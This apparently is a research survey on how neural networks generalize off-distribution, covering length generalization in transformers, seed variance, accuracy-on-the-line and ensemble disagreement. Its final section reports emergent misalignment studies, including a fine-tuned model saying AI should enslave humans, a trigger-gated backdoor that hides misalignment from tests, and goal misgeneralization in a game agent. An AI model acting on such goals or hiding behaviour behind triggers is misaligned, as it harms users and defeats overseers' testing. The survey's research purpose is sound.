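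Relative encodings may still fail when transformers copy strings longer than those in training. In a prompt with a start marker, a string and an equals sign, the distance from each symbol to its copy grows with the length of the string, so longer strings require distances not seen in training. But each symbol is as far from the start marker as its copy is from the equals sign. Chen and colleagues designed an encoding, RPE-Square, that compares such distances. After training on strings of one to five symbols, transformers with RPE-Square could copy strings of six to ten, while those with ordinary relative encodings could not. RPE-Square also extended addition from four digits to five, with nearly perfect accuracy after 200,000 training steps.

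### Tasks with short programs

Zhou and colleagues propose a way to predict on which tasks a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. They use RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Programs can't contain loops. They can compare two positions or step to a neighboring one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

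A short program can copy a string that has no repeated symbols. It finds the symbol it just wrote in the original string and writes the one that follows. If the string uses only two symbols, the one just written usually appears in many places, so the program would need exact positions. Parity requires either a loop that updates a running answer or an exact count of the ones, which can become arbitrarily large. Addition requires the program to match each digit with the digit in the same place in the other number. Carries also move from the last digit to the first, while a transformer normally writes the first digit first.

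The best evidence for the conjecture comes from changing the format of a task so that a short program can solve it. Zhou and colleagues put a label, called an index hint, before each digit so that corresponding digits had the same label. They also had the model write sums backwards. For parity, they also had it write the running answer after each 1. The table compares predictions with results.

| Task | Prediction | Result on longer inputs |
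|---|---|---|
| Copying, no repeated symbols | Success | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying, two symbols | Failure | Failure |
| Addition, usual format | Failure | Chance |
| Addition, labeled and reversed | Success | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training beyond 40 |
| Parity, answer only | Failure | Chance |
| Parity, labels and running answer | Success | All runs perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |

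The 50-digit sums for reversed addition had the longest possible chains of carries. Addition with labels but without reversal needs a longer program, and models failed on these sums. They succeeded once the training data included carry chains of all lengths, as the condition about varied data would suggest. Writing out intermediate steps can also lower accuracy. Finding the most frequent symbol in a string needs only a short program. Zhou and colleagues added steps that would seem natural to a person but require a longer program, and accuracy on longer strings fell.

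The conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will generalize, and finding the shortest program that fits the data is probably infeasible. Failing to find a short program also doesn't show that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations and may not learn the useful one.

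### A guarantee for an idealized learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove part of the conjecture for an idealized learner. The learner chooses among transformers that can read up to n tokens and that give the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that nearly minimizes a penalty on layers, attention heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions.

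The theorem covers tasks that a single algorithm can perform at every length, using positions only through fixed patterns among nearby tokens or through repeating patterns, such as every third token. For these tasks, once n is large enough, the learner's transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once n/2 reaches the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

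The tasks covered include everything one can write in C-RASP, a language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. A program for majority vote, for example, counts the ones and the zeros and checks which count is larger. A program for bracket matching checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

Huang and colleagues prove that copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length fall outside the theorem. The theorem limits how an algorithm can use positions, and under those limits the first half of an input of 2N tokens can pass only about C · log N bits to the second half, where C is fixed for a given algorithm. Copying N random bits requires passing all N, which is impossible once N is large enough. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that one can still build a transformer that copies strings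 of any fixed length. The obstacle is finding one algorithm for all lengths. A separate proof shows that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with the permitted uses of positions.

To test these predictions, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded on those that have a C-RASP program and failed on the rest. The researchers also used 17 formal languages, where the task is to predict which symbols may legally come next. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers found a program and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. One of those four only requires remembering the latest symbol other than a filler, which is easy for LSTMs, so the simplicity that matters here is specific to transformers.

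These experiments show that each of the 13 languages has some training setup that works, but an arbitrary setup may not. Huang and colleagues tried settings until they found one that worked on lengths up to 100, so results on inputs longer than those in training influenced their choice. The theorem also doesn't show that transformers must fail on tasks outside its class when test inputs are at most twice as long as training inputs. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension of the guarantee to vocabularies that grow with the input.

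### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, but doesn't give that length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first numerical bounds on it. In a simple one-layer model, the output depends mainly on the proportions of different tokens. If 30% of a million tokens are "a", a much shorter input with nearly the same proportions gives nearly the same output. Two such models that give the same outputs on all short inputs must therefore give nearly the same outputs on long ones.

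For one-layer transformers with finite precision, a sufficient length is proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ² / e².

Here e is the permitted error, S is the vocabulary size, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the period of any repeating position pattern, and τ is how far back the model treats positions individually. The first term depends on the bits of precision, p, and on γ, the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. Halving the permitted error quadruples the second term, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. For two layers, the bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

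These are upper limits, and much shorter inputs may be enough. In experiments by Izzo and colleagues, the loss leveled off as test inputs grew longer. This plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer, and higher when the target had a longer period or larger weights. The theory predicted the direction of each effect, but the experiments don't test the exact powers in the formula.

For more general transformers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two-layer C-RASP programs and for the equivalent transformers, whose attention becomes more precise as inputs grow. The proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length from the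 programs' size, checking every string up to that length would show whether this program differs from one that rejects everything, and therefore whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

A sufficient length still exists for each program size, because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but this length grows faster than any computable function of program size. The result doesn't contradict the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues, because their model limits how sharply a layer's output can change, and C-RASP programs seem to need sharper changes than it allows.

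When attention uses fixed precision, as on real hardware, a bound on how long the training inputs must be is computable, but it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues show that some tasks do require inputs this long. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2^p copies of "a". With p = 20, it rejects every string shorter than about a million tokens, so training on shorter strings can't distinguish this rule from one that always rejects.

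All these results assume that the learner perfectly fits every possible short input, but real training uses only a sample of them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the error of a learner that perfectly fits N random strings of up to K tokens, for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. As such a transformer reads a string, each token either leaves its internal state unchanged or moves it to a new state, and it never returns to an earlier state. If two transformers disagree on a long string, deleting the tokens that changed neither transformer's state leaves a string of at most C tokens on which they still disagree, where C depends on the architecture.

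With high probability, the error on strings of any length from K upward is at most

(s/(s − 1)) · B / (N · a),

where s is the number of different tokens, B reflects the complexity of the target and the learned model, and a is the chance of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If K is below C, a is zero and there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner has seen.

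With two kinds of token and C = 10, a is 1/1024 at K = 10. At K = 20 it is about 0.59, so the same guarantee takes about 600 times fewer strings. Going from 20 to 30 raises a only to 0.98, so beyond K = 20 more strings help more than longer ones. The researchers' experiments on words five times longer than those in training support the prediction that a few long strings can work better than many short ones. An earlier result that Yang and colleagues cite also suggests a threshold. Models with 50 million to 3 billion weights all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, but models trained on 30 digits could generalize to 60.

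### Learning longer lengths from a related task

A transformer can learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on longer examples of a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task failed on longer sums. Other models were also trained on two parts of addition with up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur. In the best runs, these models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the maximum length in the training data for any of the tasks.

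When the second task was to copy the first number, addition did not improve beyond 16 digits, so long inputs alone were not enough. In most cases, addition generalized better at points in training when the two tasks relied on more similar attention heads. This fits the theory about unseen positions, since a shared head can learn from one task how to handle positions that the other never uses. Transfer was also stronger with rotary encodings, a form of relative encoding, than with no position encoding.

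Pretraining can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on reversed addition and on finding the shortest path through a maze. Later versions handled longer problems better, although the model could do neither task before fine-tuning. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would miss this improvement. The results also varied considerably with the random initial weights, even with identical training data.

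### Repeating the same layers

Another approach is to use more computation on longer inputs. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which suits tasks such as addition, where a carry may have to pass through every digit. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) introduced versions for copying, parity and addition in which the number of loops depends on the problem. They generalized to longer inputs better than standard methods did.

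In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably this works. They trained looped transformers on problems of length less than 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60, with 32 training runs for binary addition and 18 for each of the other tasks. In one version, the number of loops in training equaled the input length. In another, it varied randomly by up to five from that length. In a third, the model learned a probability distribution over when to stop. The table gives the average percentage of completely correct answers, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

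| Task | Loops equal length | Loops varied | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22.1 (9.9) | 30.9 (5.9) | 45.0 (2.7) |
| Bracket matching | 66.6 (33.3) | 88.2 (18.7) | 97.5 (3.6) |
| Listing unique symbols | 78.5 (17.5) | 73.2 (9.3) | 82.8 (3.3) |
| Copying | 68.7 (13.2) | 55.9 (8.5) | 43.2 (2.7) |

The scoring behind these figures is generous, because an answer counts as correct if the model produces it after any number of loops up to two more than the input length. Accuracy on addition with learned stopping falls from 45.0% to 39.2% when the model has to choose when to stop. Even with the generous scoring, average accuracy on addition stays above 90% only up to 30 digits.

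C-RASP theory doesn't cover looped transformers, but its ranking of tasks partly holds for them. They generalized almost perfectly with learned stopping on bracket matching, which has a C-RASP program, and much worse on addition, which has none. On copying, learned stopping made results more consistent across runs but less accurate. Kuo and colleagues conclude that varying the number of loops can stabilize a computation without making it the right one for longer inputs.

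## Whether training runs agree off-distribution and benchmark scores predict it

The looped transformers' scores varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Off-distribution behavior can therefore be unpredictable in two senses. Sometimes a failure that no theory predicted occurs in every run, so a developer who finds it in one network can expect it in the next. In other cases the result changes with the seed even though all the runs score the same on ordinary test data, so testing one network reveals little about another.

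D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the first kind a structural failure. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the labels, so any network that fitted the data well would have used them. They attribute the second kind to underspecification, which means that many networks do equally well on held-out data and the training procedure doesn't determine which of them a run will produce.

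### Equal scores, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the language model BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On held-out examples from the training distribution, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

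The researchers then tested the networks on sentence pairs that expose a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. No network handled them reliably, so all the runs tended toward the shortcut, but how strongly depended on the seed.

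*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that the networks that used sentence structure and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that runs tend to split into such clusters near the point where an ability emerges.

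Image classifiers also vary between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, 0.3 on brightened ones and 2.4 on pixelated ones. Among copies of a larger model with much more pretraining, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast. In both groups, accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which copy would do best on the altered ones.

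Even a tiny problem can produce this variation. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small networks to classify the input 0 as 0 and the input 1 as 1, with no other training inputs. All of them got both right, but their predictions between 0 and 1 differed greatly. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs spread them over much of the gap and made the predictions far more alike.

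Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a speech-recognition model that contains a 2-billion-weight language model. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On new audiobooks, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. Across three runs of a model with an 8-billion-weight language model, the error rates differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

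All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results mainly through data order and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Turning dropout off left most of the variation. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the variation, but going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks increased it. More data of the same kind may therefore not reduce the variation, although the experiment could not fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

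Some variation between seeds is an artifact of small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the actual test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. The variation in the speech model also seems to be real. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test set of accented speech almost fourfold, sampling uncertainty shrank ninefold, but the differences between seeds barely changed.

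Developers can easily overlook the variation between training runs, because the error bars on benchmark scores usually reflect only the choice of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, those error bars were ±3.4 points, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large.

### How the seed decides

In an epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use, parameter values that fit the early data perfectly can still give different forecasts. The model's two unknowns are the rate b at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate b − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits b = 0.3 and D = 10, but it also fits b = 0.7 and D = 2. With the first pair, 30% of the population is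 infected at the peak, compared with under 5% with the second. A fitting program may return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In training, the two inputs are always equal, and the correct output is their common value. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.6) ends at (0.1, 0.9). The two networks agree on every training input, but if the inputs are 1 and −1, the first outputs 0.8 and the second −0.8.

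The order of the training examples makes no difference here, because every example pushes the two weights equally. It can matter in a network that learns features. Suppose each input passes through two weights in a row, both equal to a, so that its overall effect is a². Gradient descent changes each input's a in proportion to its current size, which keeps the ratio between the two inputs' weights fixed. If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the overall effects start 0.0003 apart but end at 0.8 and 0.2. A few early examples in which the inputs happened to differ could create such a gap, and training on the rest would then widen it.

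D'Amour and colleagues prove a related result for random features models. As the models grow, any two with different random hidden weights have practically the same error on new inputs from the training distribution. But one can choose a small shift of the inputs that triples one model's error and barely changes the other's.

### When benchmark scores predict shifted accuracy

Among networks with nearly equal scores, then, small differences in score are a poor guide to off-distribution accuracy. Across networks whose scores differ widely, the relationship is often remarkably regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. For many pairs, the two accuracies followed

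Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = m · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + c,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and m and c depend on the pair of test sets. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

A developer can use this relationship to predict accuracy on a new distribution, but fitting m and c requires labeled examples from that distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which takes no labels. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. The table compares the two lines for five shifts. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

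| New test data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (CIFAR-10 collected again) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 (ImageNet collected again) | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
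| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 according to the accuracy line, and 88.6% according to the agreement line, which is fitted without labels. Where accuracy and agreement both follow lines, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. When accuracy stops following a line, agreement does too, so a developer can tell from unlabeled data when not to trust the estimate.

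The tissue slides are the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The differences remained when they averaged each model over ten runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images, with an R² of only 0.44.

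Seeds can differ widely even when a line fits the accuracies well. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so if the shifted accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical model can still be about 1.5 points off the line. The choice of test data also matters. McCoy and colleagues used sentence pairs on which a particular shortcut fails, whereas CIFAR-10.1 was built to reproduce the original test set. A good linear fit under one kind of shift is not evidence that benchmark scores will predict behavior under another.

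More recent work supports the lines for some image shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images gradually, finds that ordinary and shifted accuracy still rise together, and that larger models cope better because their ordinary accuracy is higher. But *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of spurious lines among models trained on tables converted to text embeddings. Some of these models collapse, meaning they always give the same answer. Such a model's accuracy is just the share of each test set that has that label, so several of them can fall on a line without having learned anything.

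Developers can estimate a language model's performance on new text by giving more weight to labeled examples that resemble it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show that this estimate can be too optimistic if something the model doesn't represent has also changed, such as who wrote the text. They add a worst-case margin that grows with the assumed influence of the hidden factors. The user cannot measure that influence from the data, so has to judge it by comparison with visible factors.

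### Does spectral bias explain the lines?

Spectral bias is probably not needed to explain why out-of-distribution accuracy follows a line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests on the same lines as neural networks, and neither method uses gradient descent.

They offer a simpler explanation based on geometry. Suppose the inputs of two classes scatter equally in all directions around opposite centers, and a linear classifier has an accuracy of Φ(z). The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. When the inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so this movement barely changes its accuracy. The new accuracy is then about Φ(αz/γ). If each accuracy is converted to its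 z-value, all linear classifiers therefore fall near a line with slope α/γ, however they were trained.

The explanation also predicts that the line should break down when the noise added by a shift has a different pattern of variation from the original data, because such noise harms some classifiers more than others. Miller and colleagues tested this by replacing the random noise on CIFAR-10 with noise that varied in the same way as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. However, the model is too simple to be the whole explanation, because its lines have no intercept and most of the measured lines do.

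The match between the accuracy and agreement lines is harder to explain. Baek and colleagues saw it only in neural networks. Kernel methods and random features models also favor patterns with large eigenvalues, but their agreement lines had different slopes from their accuracy lines, so this preference alone probably doesn't produce the match.

Spectral theory in a broader sense does help explain how disagreement between models relates to their error off-distribution. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri et al., 2023) analyzes random features models using how much the training and test inputs vary in each direction, much as the overlap matrix does. It proves that errors and disagreements can follow lines with the same slope but different intercepts, in which case estimating error from agreement alone would give a biased result. Whether disagreement follows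 a line at all depends on which random choices the two models share, and a penalty on large weights makes the relationship only approximate.

Spectral bias could still contribute indirectly. Miller and colleagues mention a condition, due to Mania and Sra, that produces approximate lines. It holds when a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If all networks learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, their mistakes should overlap in this way. None of these papers tests that link, so the evidence so far shows only that spectral bias and the lines coexist.

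### Disagreement as a warning

Many developers train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function sin(x² + y²), whose circular ripples get closer together farther from the center. They trained six networks on points 1 to 2.2 from the center and tested them on points 2.2 to 4 from it. The average error was more than 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the six networks was less than a quarter of the error.

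Disagreement measures how far the networks' outputs are from one another, not from the truth. If their outputs are 4 too high on average and scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1, and the disagreement is only about a quarter of that. ReLU networks are especially prone to such shared errors because they all continue in nearly straight lines beyond the training data. The theory of infinitely wide networks even predicts that networks starting with an output of zero would learn exactly the same function, so their disagreement would be zero. On another target, 1/r², where r is the distance from the center, Rocha and colleagues found that disagreement was only 9% of the error at new distances.

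Training loss was no better at predicting failure off-distribution. Networks with sine activation functions fitted the ripples 10 to 100 times more closely than ReLU networks, but the sine network with the closest fit was among the worst at new distances.

Rocha and colleagues also asked which distant test points could be predicted from the training data. The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π. Training covered values of x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the test covered 4.84 to 16. Test values from 7.28 to 11.12, and from 13.57 upward, equal a training value plus 2π or 4π, and 56.3% of the test points fell in these ranges. A program that searched through formulas found sin(x² + y²) from the training data and predicted the function at these points almost perfectly. Yet they were farther from the training data on average than the other test points, and the ensemble disagreed more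 about them, so both distance and disagreement wrongly ranked them as less predictable.

That result is less of a problem than it sounds for someone who has only the ensemble, because the six networks were badly wrong on both groups of points and a warning about either would have been correct. The 56.3% also depends on knowing that the function repeats, which no one could prove from the training data alone. The more serious problem for a user is that the networks' disagreement was so small compared with their error.

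For image classifiers, disagreement is more informative. Pairs of ResNet-50 models trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the average error rate on ObjectNet had to be at least 25.5%. It was actually 74%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two classifiers can make the same mistake.

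A higher benchmark score doesn't always make unfamiliar images easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested various methods for detecting them on 56 image classifiers. Detection improved as the classifiers' ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

Adding more ReLU networks to the ensemble would not have exposed their shared error on the ripples. Networks with different activation functions might have disagreed more because they extrapolate differently, but Rocha and colleagues did not test such a mixture. A more direct check is to hold back the outermost training points and compare the networks' predictions there with the true values. Aguilar and colleagues held back such points when choosing features.

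## Whether trained behaviors of language models spread predictably

In the experiments described so far, researchers could check each output against a formula, a label or a measurement. Developers of language models also want to predict behavior that is harder to define, such as whether a model that has learned to give honest medical advice will be honest about its own mistakes. The theory concerns functions of inputs, but honesty is a pattern that people recognize across many inputs, and no one knows how to write it as a sum of waves.

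In a video-game experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the training data which goal the agent had learned. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

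In *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), participants in an alignment research program hoped to predict a network's outputs on new inputs from its kernel, which determines how a very wide network learns. Their method was to list the possible outputs and calculate which were most probable under the kernel, given the training labels. A kernel also measures how similar any two inputs are, so it could help predict whether a network will treat a lion in snow more like a husky in snow or a lion in grass.

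They conceded that abstract concepts are very hard to express in eigenfunctions. In their demonstration, which had a single number as input, most of the eigenfunctions were sine waves, and it is unclear which combination would correspond to deception. The predictions also had problems on small tasks. In the comments, one participant described a network trained on five points. At one new input, the kernel favored an output of about 3, but the trained network's curve had only a slight bump there. The participant suspected a mistake in the code or in their own understanding, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

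### Kernels measured in real models

Later researchers have calculated kernels from the gradients of trained networks instead of assuming infinite width. An eigenvector of such a kernel assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so it could represent a concept that is strong in some inputs and weak in others. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested this on a small network that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that such a network represents its inputs as sines and cosines. The leading 56 eigenvectors matched those waves almost perfectly, and the next 56 largely matched the waves it uses for the sum and difference of its inputs.

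Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, on a collection of simple stories. The kernel's leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than a standard analysis of the model's internal signals did. This is some progress on the problem of abstraction, although a part of speech is much easier to define than deception. These kernels also come from trained networks, so they mostly describe concepts a network has already learned. In the arithmetic network, however, the first group of waves was visible in the kernel before training.

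Kernel theory may suit fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, better than training from scratch. This is because the model starts with useful representations and its weights often change only a little. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalized the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones. They proved a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can be from kernel regression with the original model's kernel. When kernel regression approximated the fine-tuned model well, the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with how well the model adapted to its new task.

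If fine-tuning always worked this way, one could measure the kernel before training and predict which other behaviors would change. But Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always stay close enough to the original model for this to work. Too strong a penalty for moving away from the original can also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

### Narrow training with broad effects

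Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. It is a good test of whether the spread of trained behaviors can be predicted. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

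*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the first report of the effect, includes a control in which the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment doesn't appear in this case. Learning to write insecure code therefore causes it only when the request makes the code a betrayal of the user. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the misalignment.

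Betley, Tan and colleagues call the effect a surprising instance of out-of-distribution generalization. Later work has tried to explain why the model doesn't simply learn to write insecure code and leave its other behavior unchanged.

### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they compared the two on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights gives a low training loss, and stable if small disturbances to the weights barely raise that loss. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the broad solution was more stable, had a lower loss and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

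These properties resemble the biases found in simpler networks. Gradient descent in linear regression finds the solution with the smallest weights, and Rahaman and colleagues found that random changes to a network's weights disturb the low frequencies in its function less than the high ones. The connection to language models is an inference, but a small linear model shows how a preference for small changes can produce broad effects.

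Suppose a model's internal representation of a prompt has two parts. One has a strength of 1 for every request for help, and the other has a strength of 0.5 for requests about code and 0 for all others. Fine-tuning has to raise a "harmfulness" output by 1 on code requests. The smallest change that does so adds 0.8 to the weight on the shared part and 0.4 to the weight on the code part, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. This change also raises harmfulness by 0.8 on requests unrelated to code. A change that affects only code requests leaves the shared weight alone and adds 2 to the code weight. Its squared size is 4, compared with 0.8 for the smallest change.

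If the training data also contained ordinary requests with harmless answers, the shared weight would have to stay the same, and the model would learn the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues similarly suggest that a real model can't learn when not to generalize if its fine-tuning examples are too alike.

Researchers have also looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior elsewhere. The largest difference in behavior was about 16 points on a 100-point harmlessness scale when measured on 24 test questions, but only about 2 points on all 320 questions, so most of it was noise from the small sample. This fits the view that the narrow solution is hard to find, but all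 the runs used the same model and data, and changing the data seems more likely to matter than changing the schedule.

Harmful content may explain only part of the decline in behavior, because fine-tuning on any narrow dataset may weaken a model's earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

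### Distance from the fine-tuning data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations through it and recorded the signals in one of its middle layers. They then measured how far each prompt's signals were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts, using 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them as the distance. After fine-tuning, another language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

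The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the pattern wasn't just a property of the prompts.

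The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and averaging removes much of the noise. If distance explained only 5% of the variation among individual prompts, the ordinary correlation would be about −0.22, but averaging in groups of 20 would strengthen it to about −0.72. Distance may therefore be a good predictor of which kinds of prompt will draw harmful answers but a poor predictor of the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

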